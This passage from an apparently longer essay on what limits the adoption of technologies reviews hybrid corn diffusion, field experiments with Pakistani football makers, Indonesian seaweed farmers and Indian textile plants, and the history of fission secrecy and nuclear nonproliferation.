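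To check his dates, Griliches used yield tests to work out when hybrids had first clearly beaten the local corn in each area. The order of these dates closely matched the order in which areas reached 10%, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This is good evidence that where adoption started late, a good hybrid had usually arrived late. It does not show that farmers responded promptly, because the correlation would have been perfect even if farmers everywhere had waited exactly five years after a good hybrid appeared.

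Griliches thought that once farmers could buy suitable seed, the speed of adoption depended mainly on profit. Hybrids yielded about 15–20% more than open-pollinated corn wherever they were adapted, so they added the most bushels per acre where yields were already high. A 15% increase added 7.5 bushels an acre on land that yielded 50, and 3 on land that yielded 20. A farmer with 100 acres of the better land would therefore gain 750 bushels a year, and one with 20 acres of the poorer land would gain 60. Griliches found that yield per acre and corn acreage per farm together explained a large part of the regional differences in the speed of adoption. Hybrids spread fastest in and around Iowa and slowest in parts of the Southeast and the Mississippi Delta.

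The same two measures explained much of the variation in ceilings. By 1959 farmers in most of the Corn Belt planted almost nothing but hybrids. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, use had levelled off at roughly 30–60%, because yields were so low and erratic that hybrid seed often paid for itself only on better or irrigated land. Farmers there had had years to learn about hybrids, and many who still didn't plant them were probably right not to.

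### Profit against communication

AcaWiki's *Hybrid corn* reports that the logistic curves accounted for 98% or more of the variation in use over time. This close fit is weak evidence for any particular cause. The formula implies that growth in any year is proportional to P × (1 − P/K), which is what would happen if each user persuaded others at a steady rate until few were left to persuade. But an S-curve can also arise among farmers who never speak to one another, if they differ in how much they would gain and the seed steadily improves or gets cheaper. A few will find it worth buying at first, then many, then the rest. In a later retrospective, Griliches pointed to rising relative yields and a falling price as major driving forces.

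The rural sociologists explained adoption by differences between people. Their early adopters had more education, more contact with the world outside the community and usually larger farms. Griliches accepted that such traits might determine which farmers in an area adopt first, but he argued that they vary too little between regions, or cancel out too much, to explain why Iowa adopted hybrids faster than Alabama. He tried to explain differences between states with indexes of living standards, without success. He admitted that poor people and poor corn land were found together so often in the United States that the data could hardly separate their effects. His best evidence against poverty as the explanation was the western edge of the Corn Belt, where hybrids spread slowly although the farmers were not especially poor.

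The sociologists also accepted that profit matters. *Adopters of New Farm Ideas*, by Bohlen, Coughenour and colleagues, lists high and quick returns among the features that speed adoption, along with simplicity, visible results and the possibility of a small trial. They disagreed with Griliches more firmly over whether profit is enough. Griliches predicted that where people appear to refuse a profitable innovation, a closer look will show that it was less profitable than it seemed. Rogers (2003), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, describes a case that counts against this view. In 1601 Captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships, and they stayed healthy. By the halfway point of the voyage, scurvy had killed 110 of the 278 men on the other three. The British Navy did not adopt citrus until 1795. But rival remedies also had supporters, and a navy does not calculate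 profit as a farmer does, so the case shows that Griliches's rule has limits without refuting it for corn.

Much of this dispute comes from how each side collected its evidence. Farmers in two nearby communities had similar soil, weather and prices, so personal differences were bound to stand out. A regional average hides those differences, so soil, climate and farm size are left to explain the variation that remains. It also can't show whether a district that adopted the seed slowly had many hesitant farmers or a few who refused completely.

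Profit and communication are hard to separate even in principle. Griliches expected profit to speed adoption partly because people notice a large difference sooner than a small one. An extra 7.5 bushels an acre will stand out from the ordinary variation between fields sooner than an extra 3. Farmers in Iowa may therefore have adopted hybrid corn quickly because they had more to gain, because their trials and their neighbours' fields gave them clearer evidence, or both.

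### Was the seed really better in 1936?

Later research has questioned this debate's assumption that hybrids were plainly superior when farmers began to buy them. Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, argues that they had no clear economic advantage in 1936. He attributes early adoption to a sustained campaign by the US Department of Agriculture. The department's head, Henry Wallace, had founded the leading hybrid seed company, Pioneer Hi-Bred, and kept a financial interest in it while in office. On this account, farmers were not slow to adopt hybrids, and some bought them before they had good reason to.

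*Hybrid corn in Iowa*, a bulletin from the state's experiment station, is more favourable. It reports that ten years of yield tests had shown "certain hybrids" to be superior to the best open-pollinated varieties. Both claims could be true if the best hybrids were well ahead but the seed an ordinary farmer could get was not, especially when supplies were short. In that case, a farmer who waited until 1937 may have been well informed about the seed on sale.

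According to Sutch, drought caused much of the later rush to hybrids, because the failed harvests of the mid-1930s showed farmers that hybrids withstood dry weather better than their own corn. This would be strong evidence that a lack of knowledge had limited adoption, since the seed already had this advantage. But a drought can also leave farmers with little good seed of their own, which gives them another reason to buy some. Meyers and Rhode (2020), in *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress*, found that hybrids tolerated heat better than open-pollinated corn in Iowa between 1928 and 1942, but found no such advantage in other states. The drought explanation is therefore plausible for Iowa and weaker elsewhere, unless farmers in other states wrongly generalized from Iowa's experience.

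*The Political Economy of Hybrid Corn* goes further, casting doubt on whether crossing inbred lines caused the rise in yields at all. It compares corn with wheat, which breeders also worked hard to improve but without hybrids, and finds no special gain for corn between 1937 and 1945. Perhaps breeders could have improved open-pollinated corn just as much and left farmers free to save their seed. This possibility matters more for judging the research programme than for explaining adoption, because a farmer in 1937 had to choose among the seeds that existed.

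Iowa farmers in the 1930s lacked reliable evidence of how hybrids would perform on their own land, and in the early years they also lacked seed. Not having heard of hybrids probably wasn't what held back adoption there for most of the decade. In the Southeast, breeders first had to develop suitable hybrids. It is unknown how many Iowans would have planted hybrids earlier with better evidence, because nobody ran an experiment giving information or trial seed to randomly chosen farmers, as economists later did with football manufacturers in Pakistan.

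## Footballs in Pakistan: a better method given away free

In 2012 a group of economists gave football manufacturers in Sialkot, Pakistan, a money-saving tool, showed them how it worked and expected them to adopt it quickly. The tool was legal and free. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 firms that received it had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. A second experiment suggested that many of the other firms did not adopt it because their workers stood to lose from the change.

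### A die that wastes less material

Sialkot had about 135 producers, which together made some 30 million footballs a year. The standard ball has 20 hexagonal panels and 12 pentagonal ones. A cutter stamps them out of a sheet of artificial leather, or rexine, using a metal die and a hydraulic press. Hexagons fit together without gaps, so cutting them wastes only about 8% of the sheet. Pentagons leave gaps, and the usual die, which cuts two pentagons that share a whole side, wastes 20–24%.

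Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017, *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*) first paid a consultant $4,125 to find an improvement, without success. Then one of them, Eric Verhoogen, saw a YouTube video of a Chinese factory cutting pentagons in a different pattern. He and an architect, Annalisa Guzzini, designed a die in which neighbouring pentagons share only half a side. It yields about 272 pentagons a sheet instead of 250. They learned later that mathematicians had published the pattern in 1990 and that Wikipedia's article on pentagons showed it. One Sialkot owner had seen it in China, but no local factory the team could visit was using it.

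For the median firm, the die reduces the cost of rexine for pentagons by 6.76%. Pentagons take about a third of the rexine, and rexine with its cloth backing makes up about 45% of the cost of a ball, so the saving is

0.0676 × 0.33 × 0.45 ≈ 1.0% of the total cost.

Cutting is slower with the new die, but cutters' wages are a small part of the cost of a ball, so paying them for twice the time on pentagons would add only about 0.15% to it. The median net saving was 0.82%, or a little under two cents on a cheap promotional ball that costs $2.11 to make. That saving matters in an industry with profit margins of about 8%. The median firm would save $413 a month and recover the full cost of switching in 43 days, or in 22 if it got the die for free.

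In May 2012 the team gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms, along with a half-hour demonstration in which each firm's own cutter practised until he got 272 pentagons from a sheet. Another 18 firms received $300 in cash, the price of the die, and 79 received nothing. By August 2013 five of the firms given the die had adopted it, compared with none of those given cash and one of those given nothing. That is 14% of the firms given the die and 1% of the rest, so the gift helped, but adoption was far lower than the team had expected.

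Only one firm adopted the die without receiving anything. It was among the largest in the city, bought 40 of the dies in all, and eventually used them for its whole production. Its choice is the best evidence that the economists did not exaggerate the die's value, which we might otherwise suspect because they invented the die and estimated its value themselves.

### What the cutters stood to lose

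When the team asked the non-users why they hadn't adopted the die, ten of the 18 that answered said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to work with it. More than 90% of Sialkot's firms pay cutters by the piece, typically about 1.5 rupees (1.5 cents) a ball, however much rexine they waste. In later tests, cutters took an average of 2 minutes 52 seconds to cut a sheet with the new die, compared with about 2 minutes 15 seconds with the old one. Because the new die gets more pentagons from each sheet, the increase in time per pentagon was smaller, at roughly 17%.

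If pentagons are a third of a cutter's work, the new method would lower his hourly earnings by about 5%. If he took twice as long to cut pentagons while learning, his earnings would fall by a quarter, and he couldn't know beforehand how fast he would become. The owner would save about two rupees of material on a 211-rupee ball. Even if the cutter's earnings fell by a quarter, the owner could make up the loss by paying him half a rupee more per ball and still keep about a rupee and a half, but hardly any owner offered to.

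The London sawyers who wrecked Dingley's mill feared that a machine would take their jobs. The Sialkot cutters didn't have that fear, because the die needs slightly more labour. They would have had little reason to object to it if they had been paid a salary. The large firm that bought 40 dies did pay its cutters a monthly salary with a bonus.

Owners listened to cutters even though the cutters had an obvious interest in the answer. Atkin and colleagues explain this with a model in which the cutter knows what a new tool can do and the owner doesn't. Both want to reject a tool that is slower and saves nothing, and both want to adopt one that is faster and wastes no more material. The cutter's advice is therefore usually worth following, and it misleads the owner only about a tool that saves material but takes longer to use.

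An earlier invention fits this account. In 1994 firms began to use a die that cut two pentagons at a time instead of one, which was faster and apparently no more wasteful. All 14 owners who could remember said they had adopted it within six months of hearing about it, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance from cutters. These memories were twenty years old, but the contrast with the new die is large.

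### A month's pay for a demonstration

In September 2013 the team randomly divided the 31 firms from the first group that were still making footballs into two groups. It gave 16 firms a reminder and offered them another demonstration. It did the same for the other 15, but also explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered to pay one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings, if they showed the owner within a month that they could use the die well. Ten of the 15 firms agreed.

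Each group contained 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five firms in the payment group had adopted it and none in the other group had, although one did later. Atkin and colleagues estimate that the offer raised the probability of adoption by 32 percentage points at first and by 27 about a year later.

These numbers are so small that the finding depends on the behaviour of a couple of firms. If five of the 26 firms would have adopted anyway, a random draw would put all five in the payment group about one time in fifty. With three adopters instead of five, it would put all three there one time in nine.

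It is also unlikely that the payment worked simply by covering the firms' costs of switching. If hidden costs were large enough to put off a firm that would save $413 a month, a single payment of about $320 should have changed few decisions. In the team's simulations, a subsidy of that size raised adoption by at most 10 percentage points, provided that owners gave the die at least a 5% chance of working as described. A reminder alone doesn't explain the result either, since both groups got one. The explanation may have helped, though, because only owners in the payment group heard why their cutters might mislead them. A third group that received the explanation without the money would have shown whether it did.

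One visit shows how the payment could work. A cutter had told his owner that the new die produced only two to four extra pentagons a sheet, but privately told the team that it produced ten to twelve. When the owner asked again, the cutter repeated the low figure, but then had to cut a sheet in front of him and got 275 pentagons. The firm adopted the die. The owner had had it for over a year without knowing what it was worth, so in one sense he still lacked awareness, because his best source of information had a reason to keep it from him. At another firm the cutter turned the money down, saying it was not worth "all the tensions in future".

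Owners could have solved the problem by changing how they paid workers. When the team asked why they had not, six of 18 said workers would then expect extra pay for other things. Others thought it would seem unfair or had never considered it. One owner claimed to pay his cutter an extra 100 rupees a day for using the die and said it was no big deal, but the team could not confirm that he had made 1,000 balls with it.

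### Seaweed farmers and the size of a cutting

This kind of conflict cannot arise where one person does the work and keeps the profit, as many small farmers do. They can still miss a better method. *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) found this among seaweed farmers on the Indonesian island of Nusa Penida. They tie seaweed cuttings, called pods, to lines in shallow water and harvest them about five weeks later, and had been doing so for 18 years on average. Of 489 farmers surveyed, 98–99% could give the distance between their lines, but 86% could not say how large their pods were, and 87% would not guess the best size.

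The researchers ran two trials on the plots of 117 farmers. In the first, 65 farmers cut pods as usual, and the team sorted them into small, medium and large before planting. In the second, 52 farmers planted pods of set weights over a wider range. Switching from the average size to the best one would have raised the median farmer's income by an estimated 7% in the sorting trial and 38% in the set-weight trial. The second trial also tested pod spacing, which farmers did pay attention to, and 80% of them did best at 15 centimetres, roughly the distance they already used.

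Hanna and colleagues think the neglect of pod size sustained itself. A farmer who assumes that size doesn't matter won't keep track of it, so he never sees the contrary evidence that his uneven cutting produces every season. The spacing is still visible at harvest, but a pod's original size is not.

The farmers helped plant and weigh the trial pods and saw all the results, but they did not measurably change their methods in the next cycle. The team then gave each farmer a table showing which pod size had earned the most on his own plot. Two months later, the share of farmers who reported changing a technique had risen by 16 percentage points relative to a control group. The weight of their pods had also risen by about 7 grams relative to the control group, on an average of 106 grams.

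The effect on pod size is weak evidence because it was statistically significant only at the 10% level and came mostly from the sorting trial, where farmers had less to gain. But the average may hide some of the response, because the tables advised some farmers to use larger pods and others smaller ones. Every farmer in the trials also got a table and knew it was coming, so they had less reason to study the raw results themselves. The researchers did not measure incomes afterwards, so the gains of 7% and 38% remain estimates.

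### Advice and help in Indian textile plants

The third experiment took place in large family-owned textile firms near Mumbai, with about 270 employees each. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) describes how consultants, starting in 2008, checked 28 plants in 17 firms for 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as daily quality meetings and routine maintenance. Every plant in the experiment received a month of diagnosis and a list of recommendations. Plants in a randomly chosen group of firms also received four months of help carrying out the recommendations.

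| Share of the 38 practices in use | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants given advice and help | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Plants given advice only | 28% | 40% | 32% |

Advice alone therefore added 12 percentage points by 2011, and advice with help added 35. More than 100 other plants in the area did not change on average. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) found in *Does Management Matter?* that the new practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year. Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, reports that defects fell by about a third and that the consulting cost $75,000 a plant, a half-price rate for research. The estimated gain in profit was about $325,000 a plant each year.

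According to *Does Management Matter?*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, the firms often had not heard of these practices or did not see how they would help. The way the practices later spread supports this. Owners who had seen them work in one plant copied many of them to their other plants, which consultants had not advised, but few spread to rival firms.

Lack of information was only part of the difficulty, since the plants that received only advice had the same recommendations and carried out far fewer of them. Many directors doubted the advice until they had tried the easiest changes in one part of the factory. Firms also already had some of the information in their own records. Before the experiment, 93% of the plants that later received help were recording defects, but only 29% checked the records daily or by type of defect, and none had a standard way of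 acting on them. Hanna and colleagues interpret this as another case of the seaweed problem, with managers failing to look at what they already had. They suggest testing this by asking managers beforehand, for example, how often someone cleans the factory floor, and seeing whether those who don't know gain most from the advice. Atkin and colleagues propose instead that conflicts of interest may stop information from reaching managers.

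When the researchers returned in 2017, the gap between the two groups was still about 20 points after adjusting for each plant's starting score. Plants had tended to drop practices when a manager left or the directors were busy. The 2018 paper reports that output per worker was 35% higher in the firms that had received help, but the researchers imputed this figure because they could not afford to collect detailed production records again.

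### Being told, noticing and having a reason to act

These experiments separate three things a person may need before adopting something useful: to be told about it if it is new, to notice the facts that show its value, and to expect to gain from acting on them. Cutters in Sialkot knew about the better method and could see its value, but they did not expect to gain from using it. The seaweed farmers stood to earn more, but they did not notice the evidence in their own plots until somebody summarised it for them.

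A failed information campaign is therefore poor evidence that people already knew enough. They may not have taken in the facts that mattered, or those who did may have had nothing to gain. The same caution applies to a later Danish experiment that gave workers information about ChatGPT.

The experiments don't show how common each problem is. Each covered one industry in one place, and the researchers looked for gains that people had missed. Hanna and colleagues chose pod size partly because few farmers elsewhere in Indonesia had followed earlier advice about it. Sialkot's firms had used piece rates for decades in a trade where methods seldom changed, so owners had little reason to plan for a tool that made cutters slower. A firm that expects new tools every year might arrange its pay differently.

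## The atomic bomb: discovery, secrecy and treaties

Football makers in Sialkot left a free and profitable method unused for more than a year. Governments reacted much faster to nuclear fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus into lighter pieces. Chemists identified it in December 1938, and officials in Germany and Britain were looking into it by the following spring. Before then, no law had stopped them and they had many reasons to want new weapons, but they did not know that fission was possible. This makes the atomic bomb the strongest example of a technology limited by discovery.

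### Four years of unnoticed fission

Physicists had been splitting uranium nuclei since 1934 without realising it. That year Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles found in most nuclei, and Fermi concluded that he had made two new elements. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might instead have broken into large fragments, but hardly anyone took up the idea. Fermi won the 1938 Nobel Prize in Physics partly for the supposed new elements. That December, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the nucleus had split.

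A bomb or a power station would need a chain reaction, in which each fission releases neutrons that split further nuclei. In March 1939 groups in Paris and New York reported that fission releases neutrons, and officials soon took an interest. In Germany, Abraham Esau of the Reich Research Council convened a group of scientists in April, four months after the discovery of fission, and the army took charge in September, when war broke out. George Thomson warned the British government in the spring of 1939 and began experiments. Soviet physicists wrote to their Academy of Sciences at about the same time, and it set up a uranium commission in 1940. In France, Frédéric Joliot's team applied for a patent on a nuclear explosive in May 1939. According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, Albert Einstein's warning letter was delivered to President Roosevelt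 in October 1939, ten months after the discovery.

These studies were small. Roosevelt's committee did almost nothing for its first six months, and the United States did not formally establish the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, until August 1942. Further gaps in knowledge caused part of the delay. In 1939, Fermi, Joliot and Niels Bohr all thought a bomb was unlikely or many years away. In the spring of 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Britain, wrote a memorandum arguing that a bomb was feasible. According to *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), the memorandum apparently took them only a few days, but it gave officials a basis for a decision.

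Governments might have reacted more slowly to fission in a calmer decade. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, calls it an extraordinary coincidence that fission was discovered just as the war began, so demand for weapons rose sharply at the same time. If Fermi had recognised fission in 1934, defence ministries might have ignored it for years. But no government could have started a serious programme to build an atomic bomb in 1937, however much it wanted one, because nobody had yet discovered fission.

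### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

If discovery is the limit, scientists can in principle hold a technology back by keeping their discoveries secret. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to do this before fission was discovered. He began thinking about chain reactions in 1933, and he persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only within Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists suspected that he wanted the patent for the money. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

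Szilard was in New York when he heard of fission in January 1939. He raised the need for secrecy with Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot in Paris that he might later send a cable proposing limits on publication. Two days later, Fermi wrote to tell Joliot that Columbia was studying fission, but did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, Joliot's team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and it published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

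The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to delay them. Over the following weeks, a rival group in Washington promised to withhold future papers, the British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft backed the plan for secrecy, and Bohr went along with it despite his doubts. Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the details to Paris. Under the plan, physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would wait to print them. In the meantime, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

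Joliot's first reply called the proposal "very reasonable" but too late, because an American news service had already reported neutrons from fission. Szilard answered that the report concerned a different and harmless result. Joliot cabled back that he favoured publishing at once. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot believed in open science. His team expected nuclear power long before nuclear weapons, and needed credit for its discoveries to raise money. The French also doubted that every laboratory would honour a pact whose only visible backers were two refugees. Joliot's team might have found the pact more believable if Fermi or Bohr had written in support.

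On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it is. It prompted Thomson's warning in Britain and letters from three German physicists to ministries in Berlin. Weart concludes that the campaign for secrecy nearly succeeded and then "failed disastrously". This may overstate what secrecy would have achieved, because the March paper was already in print and the head of research at the German army's ordnance office had told his staff to collect everything published on fission. Withholding the April paper would probably have delayed official work by some months, which might have mattered.

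American physicists did adopt secrecy a year later. In early 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded a graduate student to hold back his thesis. Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that reactors could produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. In June two Berkeley physicists published a closely related result because they had not seen its connection with fission, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then used his place on a scientific committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks his group had imposed complete censorship on fission research in the United States, without government involvement.

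Breit promised physicists eventual credit for the withheld papers, but the 1939 plan had also protected their claims to priority. The main difference was that Germany was now defeating France. Ernest Lawrence, the leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier. The restraint depended on a norm among physicists, which changed only when the danger was obvious to almost everyone.

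### Did a mistaken measurement stop the Germans?

One of the results withheld in 1940 was Fermi and Herbert Anderson's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This mattered because a reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, which is a form of carbon, and heavy water, which is rare and costly to produce. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the finding, but he agreed when a senior colleague at Columbia made the same request.

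In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured much higher neutron absorption in graphite than the Americans had, and the German programme turned to heavy water, of which it never obtained enough. Weart thought that if the Americans had published their figure, "the course of World War II might conceivably have been changed". On this view, a mistaken measurement misled the Germans, and secrecy kept them from correcting it. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading theorist, encouraged that story after the war. In 1967 he blamed Bothe for overlooking the air between his graphite blocks.

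Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject this explanation. They simulated the experiment and found that even 1% of air would have more than doubled the absorption. Bothe's data instead fit closely packed graphite containing traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist in Göttingen, detected boron at about the right level a few months later. Bothe's result was about a fifth too high, but the American figures contained the same error because both sides relied on the same inaccurate pre-war data. His practical conclusion was correct, since the best German graphite was too impure.

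The Americans came close to abandoning graphite too. One manufacturer told Szilard that removing the boron would take more research than it wanted to do. In the winter of 1941–42 two physicists visited a small firm in Pennsylvania and learned that it used an exceptionally pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite. The government then gave the physicists' orders priority over everything else the industry was making. Germany had received no American petroleum coke since January 1940, and its steelworks were short of other kinds.

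Publishing Fermi's figure would therefore have helped the Germans less than Weart supposed. Heisenberg had predicted almost the same value in 1939. By February 1942 the army knew that impurities had affected Bothe's sample, but it considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. An earlier warning might have started the search for better graphite sooner, but it would not have given the Germans the coke they needed to make it.

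Whichever moderator it chose, Germany never had a serious bomb programme, and historians also disagree about why. Walker (2014) argues in *Eine Waffenschmiede* that Heisenberg and his colleagues certainly knew their research was leading towards a bomb, though they were increasingly torn about it. According to Popp and colleagues' summary of his books, Walker holds that the scientists did what they could with their resources. New weapons had low priority while Germany was winning, and when the war turned in the winter of 1941–42 the army wanted only projects that would produce results in time.

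Popp and colleagues reply that the scientists never tried. Nobody in Germany wrote an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, and no official asked for one, so the army had no basis for deciding on a large programme. Germany's wartime nuclear effort cost about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. Popp and colleagues think a few plutonium bombs might just have been possible if work had begun in earnest by mid-1940, but Germany had just beaten France then and saw no need for them.

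In Walker's account, priorities were the main limit on the German bomb project, while Popp and colleagues add that a piece of knowledge was also missing. The V-2 is evidence that the regime could fund a weapon it believed in, so cost alone does not explain why Germany did not build a bomb. But a feasibility study in 1942 would probably have come too late to help, and Popp and colleagues admit that they can only speculate about why no German physicist attempted one earlier. Bothe's measurement is not decisive in either account.

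### What the silence gave away

Secrecy can alert a rival to the research it is meant to hide. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission. He correctly inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. The government ordered work to resume that September. Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on the British project, so it is unclear how much difference the letter made.

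Peierls followed German journals in the first years of the war and drew the opposite conclusion about Germany, that it had no crash programme. He was also right. Some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays appeared in Germany during the war, many by scientists a bomb project would have needed. Yet Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the American weapons laboratory, warned in 1944 that one such paper might be a deliberate deception. Breit's censorship hid the content of American research but revealed its importance. To hide both, the Americans would have had to keep publishing harmless papers under the same scientists' names.

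### After the secret was out

The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 showed every government that an atomic bomb was possible. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* quotes physicists who submitted a book on the subject to a publisher in early 1946. They wrote that any physicist of any nationality could work out its contents from the official American report and the recent literature. In the 1960s, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Nth Country Experiment tested whether three young physicists with no weapons experience could design a bomb from unclassified information. The laboratory's experts apparently judged their design credible.

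Producing the nuclear material for the first atomic bombs cost far more than designing them. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. By the end of 1945, Oak Ridge and Hanford, the two sites that made the material, had cost about $1.6 billion, while the design laboratory at Los Alamos had cost about $74 million, less than 4% of the project's total. Later programmes could avoid some of the dead ends, but even with a design they still needed the material.

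In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, although CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that dozens have the money and skills to build them. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired weapons. The ten are today's nine and South Africa, which later dismantled its bombs. So 21 of the 31 never acquired a weapon, and 14 of those never got beyond exploring.

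The totals depend on what counts as a programme. Another published summary of Bleek's paper gives 16 launched programmes instead of 17. The political scientists Jo and Gartzke record no programme for Australia, which took part in a British project in the 1950s, or for Egypt, whose ambitions they think never became a real programme. AICGS's *The U.S. and German Approach to Non-Proliferation* counts at least 19 states that lastingly reduced their intention or ability to have nuclear weapons, some because they were forced to. One count of the countries that had the technical capacity to build a bomb at some time between 1939 and 2012 is also 31, but that is a different measure and the two lists need not match. On all these counts, most of the states that considered the bomb did not end up with one.

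### Materials, allies and governments

Controls on the supply of fissile material may have limited the spread of nuclear weapons, since the material is the expensive part of a bomb. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation between 1950 and 2000. States that received help were more likely to pursue weapons and to acquire them, even if the help consisted only of a research reactor or training for scientists. Some of this association may arise because governments that already want a bomb have more reason to ask for help. Supply controls raise the cost of a bomb, but cost has not been an absolute barrier, since Pakistan and North Korea both built weapons.

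Alliances give states both protection and something to lose. South Korea worked towards a bomb in the 1970s even though it had a treaty with the United States and American nuclear weapons on its soil. American plans to withdraw troops had made that protection look less certain, and American pressure then helped to stop the work. The threat of sanctions may also deter some governments from ever starting a programme. Reviewers in an ISSF roundtable on Nicholas Miller's book about American policy point out that this makes sanctions hard to assess, because the sanctions that researchers can observe fall mainly on the leaders who fear them least.

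Domestic politics mattered most clearly in Argentina and Brazil, where civilian governments replaced military ones in the 1980s and gave up the option of a bomb. Ukraine had several reasons to give up the Soviet warheads it inherited in 1991. According to HCSS (2025), a research institute in The Hague, Ukraine could have turned them into its own nuclear force. In 1994 it promised to give them up in return for security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States. HCSS adds that staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have made Ukraine a pariah when it was seeking recognition as an independent democracy.

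### How much did the treaty do by itself?

The treaty came into force in 1970. All but five of its members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes the treaty as weak in its early years, and lists six states with active weapons programmes that stayed out: Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Four of the six built weapons. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil joined in the 1990s, after deciding not to have nuclear weapons. These cases fit the sceptics' view that states join when they do not want a bomb anyway.

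Supporters can reply that no state has built a weapon while under the treaty's inspections. North Korea left in 2003, three years before its first test. The most worrying case of cheating is Iraq, a member that in 1991 may have been less than a year from testing a bomb. The war over Kuwait, rather than inspections, exposed its programme. The agency then took on the duty of looking for hidden sites as well as checking declared ones. Even so, inspectors largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

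The treaty has no means of enforcement, so it depends, as that attack shows, on states that are willing to act. CFR's *The History of Nuclear Proliferation* ends its timeline with American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. Inspectors supply information, and governments decide whether to respond with sanctions or force. Each would achieve much less without the other, so there may be no single answer to how much the treaty achieves by itself.

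Statistical studies have not settled whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduced proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 earlier studies associated the treaty with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to improve on them in 2016 by comparing members and non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member.

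Even a gap that large could appear if the treaty had no effect. Suppose that 90 states have joined a treaty and 15 have not, and that five states in each group want a bomb. Each of those ten has a 20% chance of pursuing one in any year, whether or not it is a member, and the other states have no chance. On average, one member and one non-member will be pursuing a bomb in any year, which is 1.1% of members and 6.7% of non-members. These are almost exactly the rates that Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated.

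Fuhrmann and Lupu's matching is designed to remove this problem, but it succeeds only to the extent that observable facts indicate which governments want a bomb, and such governments have good reason to hide it. The two researchers calculate that the hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result, but smaller ones could still have exaggerated it. The political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow has since argued in a book that the treaty works, drawing on declassified documents and new data. There is fairly good evidence that inspections make a secret programme harder to run and easier to stop. It is reasonable to believe that the treaty has also reduced the number of attempts, but the sixfold difference is not a reliable measure of how much.

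The binding limit on the bomb therefore changed over time. Before December 1938 it was that fission had not been discovered, and for about two years afterwards missing knowledge still held back the major powers. By 1942 resources and priorities mattered more, as the contrast between Germany and the United States shows. The governments that considered a bomb after 1945 knew that one could be built, and most of them stopped because of the money or materials it would require, or the allies or standing they would lose.

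## Nuclear power in the United States: regulation, cost and demand

A nuclear power station runs the same kind of chain reaction as a bomb, but slowly, and uses the heat to make steam that drives a turbine. American utilities had ordered more than 200 reactors by the mid-1970s, then almost stopped ordering them. People who think regulation is the main limit on technology cite this case more than any other.

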